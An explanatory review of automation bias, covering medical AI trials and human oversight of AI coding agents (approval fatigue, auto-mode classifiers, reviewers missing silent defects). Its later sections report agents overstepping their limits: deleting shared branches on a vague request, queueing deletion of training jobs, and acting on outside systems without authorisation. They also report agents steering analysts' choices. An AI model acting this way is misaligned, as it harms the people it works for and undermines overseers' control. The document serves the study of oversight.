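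In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans. They read each scan with and without an AI's marks, some of which pointed to harmless features. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the false marks, but only seven of 30 with them. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times out of 30 in both conditions. This suggests that experience can fully protect a reader from being misled by false marks, but the nine readers were split into three groups, so one unusually independent person could have produced much of the difference.

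A language model can give reasons for its advice, which might help a doctor notice a mistake. Its fluent, confident wording might also make a mistake more persuasive, although *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of what happens when AI advice is wrong. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

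Three assessors scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent for doctors given error-free recommendations and 73.3 per cent for those given flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Doctors given flawed recommendations chose the correct diagnosis first in 76.1 per cent of cases, compared with 90.5 per cent for the other group.

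These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because they include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the loss on the other three would have been about 28 points.

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), dates from about three weeks before the trial began, which makes it less likely that the researchers chose their comparison after seeing the results. The main weakness is that every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice but not that it is worse than no advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without preventing the problem.

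*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and incorrect advice reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline. The article also reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations do not reliably prevent this and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

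### Gaining little from good advice

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that is better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some doctors the language model GPT-4 along with their usual resources, and others only the usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the 50 participants, 26 fully qualified doctors and 24 still in specialist training, had an hour to work through up to six written cases, and that assessors scored their reasoning as well as their diagnoses.

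The doctors with the model had a median score of 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the others, and spent less time on each case (519 seconds against 565), but neither difference was statistically significant. On the same cases, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to the model therefore gave doctors about an eighth of the improvement they could apparently have had by copying its answers.

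This looks like disuse, but the scores do not show why the doctors gained so little. A doctor who dismisses a correct diagnosis from the model has neglected useful help, but one who gets a vague answer to a vague question has not rejected anything. *From Tool to Teammate* notes that researchers had suggested the doctors gained little because they lacked skill in questioning the model.

The cases may also have favoured the model. Somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and written down what mattered, which is a large part of a doctor's job. The model outperformed the doctors on these summaries, but it might not have the same lead with a patient who mentions the important symptom only as the appointment ends.

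If the problem lies in how doctors use the model, better training or a different way of working should help. *From Tool to Teammate*, a 2025 randomised trial, tested a version of GPT-4 with standing instructions to collaborate with the doctor on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) tested a more radical change, in which an AI made suggestions during a simulated consultation while the doctor was still asking questions. The 2026 paper cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they have training in AI or use it in a collaborative workflow. It also cites a later randomised trial of GPT-4 in patient-care tasks, which found a modest improvement.

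This evidence makes it plausible that a poor workflow, and not only doctors' reluctance, limited the gains in the trial by Goh and colleagues. But a workflow that gets doctors to use more of a model's good advice may also lead them to use more of its bad advice. The simulated consultations also showed a sign of overreliance, and the doctors in Pakistan had received the kind of training that is supposed to help. A test of a new workflow therefore needs to include some wrong recommendations, because otherwise doctors who trust the model too much will appear to be using it well.

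### Telling right advice from wrong

A doctor using an AI can do better than either would alone, but only if the doctor can tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75 of 100 patients correctly, and an AI diagnoses 85 of them correctly. Both are right about 65 patients, only the AI is right about 20, only the doctor is right about 10, and both are wrong about 5.

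The doctor now sees the AI's answers and can change their own. If the doctor keeps every answer the AI agrees with, and the AI's advice does not help with the five patients both get wrong, the result depends on the 30 disagreements in which either the doctor or the AI is right.

| What the doctor does in the 30 disagreements | AI's 20 right answers accepted | AI's 10 wrong answers rejected | Correct diagnoses in 100 |
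|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0 | 10 | 75 |
| Always follows the AI | 20 | 0 | 85 |
| Follows the AI half the time, at random | 10 | 5 | 80 |
| Overrules it often | 10 | 9 | 84 |
| Usually tells which answer is right | 18 | 6 | 89 |

If the doctor follows the AI with the same probability *p* whether it is right or wrong, the expected number of correct diagnoses is 65 + 20*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 75 + 10*p*. This is at most 85, so no general level of trust will make the pair more accurate than the AI alone.

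To be more accurate than the AI alone, a doctor using its advice must fix more errors than they introduce by rejecting its correct diagnoses. For example, a doctor who frequently overrules the AI might correct nine of its ten mistakes, which would look impressive in a review of only the AI's errors. But if the doctor also rejects ten correct diagnoses, the pair gets one fewer case right than the AI would alone.

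In Lee and See's terms, the doctor needs trust with high specificity. Improving on the AI's accuracy also gets harder as the AI gets better. If the AI were wrong about only two patients whom the doctor would have diagnosed correctly, the doctor could add at most two correct diagnoses, and rejecting two of the AI's correct diagnoses would cancel that gain.

As with the online shop's refunds, the seriousness of each mistake matters as well as the number. If a doctor rejects two correct AI diagnoses of a mild rash but catches one heart attack that the AI missed, the score falls, but the doctor has probably helped the patients overall.

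### Loss of skill after adopting AI

Doctors usually need to be able to do a task themselves to recognise wrong advice about it, and using AI might weaken that ability. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of an endoscopist's work is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

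In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the endoscopist's screen. As part of a randomised trial, the centres used the program on some days and not on others.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the program arrived with 648 from AI-off days in the three months afterwards. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 27.6 years' experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On AI days the rate was 25.3 per cent.

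Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they decide without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when using AI, as though waiting for it to mark something.

The study is observational, so it cannot establish that AI caused the fall in the detection rate. The centres randomised which days AI was used but not when it was introduced, so anything else that changed between the autumn and the winter could also have lowered the rate.

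On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that this extra work could have left doctors tired or short of time.

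The patients examined after AI arrived were also slightly younger and included more men. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a significant fall. However, Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that they had no data on withdrawal time, the time the endoscopist spends drawing the camera back out and inspecting the bowel, so they could not adjust for it. A hurried endoscopist might withdraw the camera faster and miss more growths without having lost any skill.

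Detection with AI was lower than it had been before the centres introduced the program, although the difference was not statistically significant. This result fits either explanation. Endoscopists might have become worse at the task, with AI making up only part of the loss. Or clinics might have been busier, or patients might have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection whether or not endoscopists used AI. Comparing these centres with similar ones that had not introduced AI would help separate the explanations, because the suspension of screening would have affected both groups of centres.

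If AI did cause the fall, this also affects how to interpret randomised trials that compare examinations with and without AI. After these centres introduced AI, detection was 2.9 percentage points higher in examinations with AI than in those without it, but still 3.1 points lower than before. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits because using AI had already worsened endoscopists' unaided detection. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the endoscopists in each trial's comparison group had been using AI.

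Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead. In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". A doctor who expects AI to spot growths may spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is missing or wrong. They recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI and scheduling regular practice with it switched off, much as Bainbridge wanted plant operators to take manual control for part of each shift.

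Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to critics, including van de Sande and colleagues, that their work was hypothesis-generating. They called for rigorous trials to test whether the effect was real.

A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found a polyp, or growth, at least 5 millimetres across.

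| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced endoscopists while they had it, but did not help the experienced group. Neither group's detection rate changed significantly between the periods before and after AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may have been less willing to use the tool effectively, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. The experienced group's lack of improvement could reflect disuse, or those doctors may already have been finding most of the larger growths.

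The Polish and Norwegian results may be compatible. The Polish endoscopists were switching between AI and non-AI days, so they may have kept the habit of waiting for the AI's mark. The Norwegians had stopped using AI, and the study followed them for months afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. A temporary loss would fit a change of habit better than the slow decay of skill that Bainbridge described.

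However, the Norwegian trial cannot rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval runs from about 23 per cent, which would be a fall, to about 31 per cent, which would be a rise. The trial also had no group that went without AI throughout, so doctors' ordinary improvement over time could have hidden a decline. Some inexperienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period.

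### A screening programme that shares out the reading

The strongest evidence that doctors and AI can work well together comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to this procedure or to one supported by AI.

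Lund University, which led the trial, explains that the AI gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined how many radiologists would read it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* specifies that one radiologist read mammograms with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

This reduced the number of readings by 44 per cent. If every 100 women would otherwise have needed 200 readings, they now needed about 112, so about 12 of the women had a second reader.

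Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The most important outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a woman's clear screening result and her next screening. Many are cancers that the screening missed. The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* reports the counts.

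| Outcome | With AI support | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers over two years | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The rate of interval cancers per 1,000 women was 12 per cent lower with AI support, but the difference of 11 cases could easily be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not appreciably worse than standard reading, and it met that test with far less work for radiologists. The higher share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who correctly got a clear result, was 98.5 per cent in both groups, according to the Institut national du cancer, which reproduces the trial's abstract.

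Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared during the next two years. Without AI, the other 65 would probably have been found later, or perhaps never. Treating a cancer that would never have caused trouble harms the patient. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* views the extra detections favourably because most were invasive cancers that were still small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up should show how many women benefited.

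This workflow limits wrong reliance mainly by using the AI's score to decide how many radiologists look at a mammogram, but not to clear a woman without any radiologist looking. If each radiologist missed a quarter of cancers, and two radiologists made their mistakes independently, together they would miss about 6 per cent. When the AI wrongly gave a cancer a low score, one radiologist would still have a 75 per cent chance of finding it, compared with no chance if a low score were enough to send the woman home.

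The AI also saves work mainly where the risk is lowest. Most women with low scores do not have cancer, so a second reading would rarely help them. Radiologists can spend the saved time on the mammograms that most need it. This is close to what Parasuraman and colleagues recommended, since the machine has the most authority over the least risky decisions.

The design does not eliminate automation bias. A radiologist who knows that a mammogram has a low score may look at it less carefully, and there is no second reader to catch a mistake. The trial's results include any such harm, which is reassuring about the system as a whole, but they do not show how often it happened.

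Another Swedish-style safeguard would be to keep the AI's opinion from the radiologists until they had given their own.

 

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The AI could therefore add a suspicion but could not lead a radiologist to dismiss one during the first reading. However, every mammogram still needs two radiologists, so this design gives up the savings that MASAI achieved.

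MASAI's results may also depend on how experienced the radiologists were. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* reports that most of them were experienced, and that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong suggestions, so a hospital that gave the single readings to junior staff would be relying on the people least likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

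## AI coding agents and the people who approve their actions

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. A coding agent is one that writes and changes software. Someone supervising it may have to make dozens of small decisions in an hour, most of them about harmless commands, whereas the radiologists in the Swedish trial had one main judgement to make about each mammogram. The agent becomes an autonomous system when its user lets it act without approving each step.

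### From a request to a series of commands

A programmer might ask a coding agent to find out why a shop's website shows the wrong delivery dates. To read the file that calculates the dates, the language model has to send a request to a program on the programmer's computer, which opens the file and returns its contents. The model uses them to produce its next request, which might be to search for related files, change a line or run the shop's tests. If a test fails, the model might request another change. This continues until the model produces a final report or a question for the programmer, or until the programmer interrupts.

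The AI company Anthropic makes a coding agent called Claude Code, built on its language model Claude. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Claude Code, by default, asked the user before running a command or modifying a file. This default is level 5 in the 2000 model.

Auto-approve is a setting that lets an agent act without asking before each step. It moves the agent to about level 7, where the machine acts and then informs the person. The programmer can still watch the commands and stop the agent, but the agent keeps working if the programmer steps away.

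Users who are tired of prompts can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes cannot spread, but they have to configure it for each new thing the agent needs to reach. They can also turn the prompts off. In March 2026 Anthropic added a third option, auto mode, in which a second AI model (the classifier) reviews the riskier actions in place of the user. The agent can edit files inside the project without this review because programmers can inspect and undo those edits later. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way, and after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session it has to ask the user.

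Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most of the company's individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has a similar automated reviewer. It blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it examines, and users are interrupted in only about 7 per cent of the chats that use it.

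### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people supervise Claude Code as they get used to it. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 per cent of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40 per cent.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.

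Anthropic's interpretation is that users get better at choosing when to intervene as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The other interpretation is that experienced users supervise less. An agent that no longer waits for approval does more before anyone checks it, so there is more to interrupt, and the extra interruptions may not make up for the approval prompts that users no longer read.

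Either kind of change could produce the same interruption rates. The table shows three invented users over 100 turns, assuming every interruption stops a bad action.

| User | Bad actions attempted | Refused at a prompt | Interrupted | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 30 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Experienced, supervising less | 30 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Experienced, supervising better | 12 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Both experienced users interrupt nine times, but one misses three times as many bad actions as the new user and the other misses almost none. The study has no data equivalent to the last column, which would show which of the two interpretations is right. Researchers could collect this data by examining a sample of sessions for harmful actions, or by planting known mistakes, and recording how many the user stopped and how soon.

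Real interruptions are also less informative than the invented ones. In a sample of 500,000, only 32 per cent supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent because the user had already received enough help. If those shares apply to experienced users, such users correct the agent in about three turns out of 100.

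New users also may not come to behave like the experienced users after a few months. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged nearly five a day. People who use a tool that heavily may have been more willing to trust it from the start, and those who disliked it had probably left. Anthropic mentions two further explanations: experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and the default settings steer beginners towards approving each action.

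Some of the company's internal figures support its interpretation. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But Claude itself judged which tasks had succeeded, and employees of an AI company are unusually well placed to know what its product does badly.

Anthropic was studying its own product, and it has a commercial interest in finding that people can safely give agents more freedom. It also argued that if lawmakers required people to approve every action, the rule would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The figures may still be right, and hardly anyone else could have collected them, but Anthropic's interest in the result is a reason to want the same measurements from someone who does not sell the agent.

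### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission prompts may stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In March 2026 it reported that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, and in August it reported 97 per cent.

A high approval rate does not by itself mean that people are careless. If 30 of every 1,000 commands are dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 per cent of them. A reviewer who refuses 30 commands at random will also approve 97 per cent, but will catch only about one of the dangerous ones. Judging reviewers by their approval rate therefore requires knowing which commands they should have refused.

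Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. This suggests that people read plans more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. A programmer may reject a safe plan because they would rather solve the problem another way, but they rarely have such a preference about whether to run the tests.

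Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts tiresome. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking for approval of commands. These people have accepted the agent but rejected the means of supervising it, much like the Tesla owners who fooled the cabin camera.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

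To measure attention directly, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for what they were told was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it had no effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

The testers refused 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. They refused about 17 per cent of those that came early in a session, but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

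This fits Parasuraman and colleagues' gauge experiments, in which people monitored a machine poorly after it had behaved consistently for a while. But the fall from 17 to 5 per cent may exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Testers who approve everything instantly get through more prompts than those who read them. Unless the planted command was timed at random, the late commands may therefore have gone mostly to people who had never been careful.

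The testers also had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, because they were in a test environment with no project of their own to lose. Someone who sees a command to erase a folder of made-up files might sensibly let it through. The experiment shows that an approval step can fail almost completely, but 13.6 per cent is probably too low an estimate for an engineer whose own work is at risk.

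Adding human review to the classifier would have made little difference. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier had allowed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6 per cent. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. They caught only six, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to recognise.

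Anthropic's other comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model rated how much harm each session did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users choose their own mode, though, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as the company advises.

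The classifier also performs less well on the cases that matter most. In the March tests it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. It usually identified these actions as dangerous but misclassified them as having the user's consent. The case for auto mode depends on how few people carefully review every action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* concedes that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who does.

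### Checking the finished work

A user who approves commands without reading them could still catch mistakes by examining the result. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people do this. The study began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI, several of whom described accepting output they had not really evaluated. One reported not looking at much of what an agent was doing "unless it is not working".

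Thirty-six people who knew at least the basics of the programming language Python each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had an obvious defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

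One task was to add up a customer's charges. The code with the silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a customer who paid $40 and was refunded $40 would still have a total of $40. The supplied example did not reveal the defect, but anyone who tested a charge with an equal refund would have seen it immediately.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. Most participants had not simply accepted the code, as shown by how many reached each stage.

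| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The remaining two fixes came about in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where people reran an example that already worked or asked the agent to check its own code without telling it what to look for. In five tasks, the participant had the wrong answer on the screen and did not realise what it meant.

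Participants' confidence hardly reflected whether the defect remained in the code. In 34 of the 43 tasks where it did, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they didn't.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. In the Technology Acceptance Model, familiarity with the tool would raise its perceived ease of use, but it did not make people detectably better at judging the tool's work.

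An obvious failure may make people more careful, but a single success afterward may be enough to end that effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when the agent did one task correctly in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive because the second group had only six people.

The overall success rate is a poor guide to real programming, because it depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the defects in the billing task and 8 per cent of those in another. They also had nothing at stake, and one said the tasks had not seemed worth much effort. The finding about confidence is more likely to apply elsewhere, since participants were about equally confident whether or not they had found the defect.

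### A clearer account of what the agent did

Giving users a better record of the agent's work may help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of this approach using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that carries out tasks on the web. Magentic-UI lists every step it takes, with explanations and screenshots.

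In the first study, 12 employees of a technology company used the unmodified agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. Most often the agent had failed to find the youth price and estimated one, and only half of the people affected noticed. They found the record long and repetitive, though it contained the information they needed.

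The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39 per cent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, the lowest rate, and 65 per cent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, the highest. The summaries came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process, but a sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

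For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface, compared with 271 seconds with the old one. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9 to 77.1 per cent, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48.

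The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain of two correct judgements came from rejecting fewer right answers. But people who accepted a wrong answer became more confident in it, and their average rating rose from 3.64 to 4.82 out of 7.

These participants would have told a designer that the new display helped, and it did save them time. But it also raised their trust in wrong answers without improving their ability to spot them, the outcome Lee and See warned designers about. With only 12 participants, the study cannot rule out a useful improvement in accuracy. Participants could also look up the answers in a browser, which may have hidden a difference between the displays.

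### When the agent has an opinion

In the cases so far, the agent's work was either right or wrong. But much professional work involves choosing between reasonable options, and an agent can influence those choices too. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic tested this in an experiment published in October 2026. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes the experiment in detail.

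Fifty analysts used Claude Code to assess an advice programme run by a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make four choices of method, such as how to measure a farm's productivity, and each choice had two defensible options. Unknown to the analysts, the researchers picked one option at random for each choice and instructed the agent to argue for it without misrepresenting the data.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 50 per cent agreement, so the agent apparently persuaded 36 of every 50 analysts who would otherwise have disagreed with it. Among analysts who had stated a preference before hearing the agent's case, 60 per cent changed their minds when it argued for the other option, compared with 6 per cent when it agreed with them.

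When asked afterwards for their reasons, 77 per cent reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15 per cent said where the arguments came from. Just over half of those who answered a final questionnaire thought the recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that people can follow a sound argument without giving up their independence. The researchers had set up the agents to push analysts, and every option was defensible, so no analyst made a mistake by agreeing. The effect on the final recommendation was also weaker. When the agent's choices favoured expanding the programme, 54 per cent of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36 per cent when its choices did not. This difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

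These objections are fair, and they mean that the experiment does not demonstrate misuse, but its result still matters for approval. An analyst who signs off a report will usually believe they are vouching for their own judgement. If thousands of analysts use the same agent, an arbitrary preference in it could bias all their reports in the same direction without any individual reviewer seeing anything wrong.

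### Whether overseeing an agent wears out the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that human oversight, as companies now practise it, gradually makes people less able to oversee agents. Nobody can test an agent in advance on every sequence of actions it might take, so somebody has to supervise it while it runs. That person needs attention, knowledge of the task and an understanding of what the agent is doing, and extended use of automation weakens all three.

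Much of this is Bainbridge's argument applied to new machines. Mitchell and colleagues add that the user of an agent has two conflicting jobs, since the person who wants the task finished is also supposed to delay it for checks. They also point out that an agent produces reasoning, plans, tool requests and output faster than anyone can read them. They warn that careless approvals could help shape the next agent, because companies often train models on people's responses.

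They recommend improving human oversight of agents rather than ending it. They want developers to add pauses at important points and displays that help users regain their understanding of the situation. They also want employers to train people to recognise fatigue, rotate them between jobs and make sure they keep practising the skills that oversight requires.

The best objection is that the argument shows the weakness of one kind of oversight, in which a person approves a stream of actions. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters. A classifier could handle the routine commands without fatigue and leave people a few decisions worth thinking about. On this view, approval fatigue is a reason to ask people less often, and the extra friction that Mitchell and colleagues want could worsen the fatigue if added in the wrong places.

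There is also little evidence so far that using agents weakens people's skills. In the study of 36 people by Dissanayake and colleagues, those who often delegated work to agents found about as many defects as those who seldom did. The study compared people at a single point in time, however, so it could easily have missed a slow decline.

The problem remains despite this objection. When a classifier repeatedly blocks an agent, it passes the decision to a person, who sees only the hard cases and has not been following the work. Programming skill also appears to help people find silent defects. If programmers keep that skill mainly by writing code, a company whose agents write all its code will need another way to maintain its programmers' skill, however it handles permission prompts.

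### Deleted branches

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents in which its agents went wrong. In one, an engineer asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on software, and programmers often keep copies on their own computers and on a server they share with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and deleted them.

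According to Anthropic, the engineer may have meant only the local copies. The request sounded like one decision but left the agent with three: which branches counted as old, which copies to delete, and whether to show anyone the list first. The agent also had permission to delete from the shared server, which it would not have needed to delete only local copies. Anthropic does not say how much work was lost.

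The agent carried out a plausible reading of a vague instruction. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, and it is not a malfunction in the ordinary sense. It would have helped the engineer to know that the agent was reliable at finding branches but unreliable at guessing how far a request extended, which is what Lee and See mean by functional specificity. Trusting the agent more or less in general would not have helped much.

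Several ordinary precautions would have limited the damage. An agent with permission to delete only local copies could not have deleted branches on the server. If the server had kept deleted branches for 30 days, the engineer could have restored them. The engineer could also have asked for a list of the branches before deleting them. The first two precautions are more dependable than a prompt because they work even if nobody is paying attention.

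An agent with more access can do more damage. In a later case, an agent at Anthropic tried to stop processes across about 2,000 computing units and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged those commands before they ran. During 2026, laboratories' agents also acted on outside organisations' systems without authorisation, including in cases mentioned in The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*.

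How often a person should check an agent therefore depends largely on whether its mistakes can be undone. Suppose a task has 60 one-minute steps and at most one mistake, which spoils all the work after it until somebody checks. Each check takes three minutes and always finds the mistake. Checking once at the end takes three minutes, but if there is a mistake, it wastes about 30 minutes of work on average. Checking every ten steps takes 18 minutes in total and reduces that waste to about five minutes. The frequent checks save time overall only if more than 60 per cent of tasks contain a mistake.

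That calculation changes if step 40 deletes the shared branches, because no later check can restore them. A single prompt before that step would be more useful than all the others. Such steps may be rare enough to make this practical. In nearly a million tool requests from Anthropic's business customers and other developers, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. A person who had to approve only those would have far fewer prompts to read and a better reason to read each one. Someone, or some program, would still have to recognise the irreversible steps in advance, and the agent that deleted the branches had treated the deletion as tidying up.

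### More work than anyone can read

Even an attentive reviewer has limited time. Inc. Russia reports that, in Anthropic's study of its own staff, the agents' combined working hours passed the employees' in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. Over half a year, the number of changes each engineer saved to the company's code rose fivefold. The agents spent 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to reply.

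An engineer who used to review ten changes a day, at six minutes each, spent an hour a day on review. Reviewing 50 changes with the same care would take five hours, and fitting them into one hour would leave 72 seconds for each. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants took nearly 11 minutes on average to complete a task in which they found a silent defect, even though each program was only a single function.

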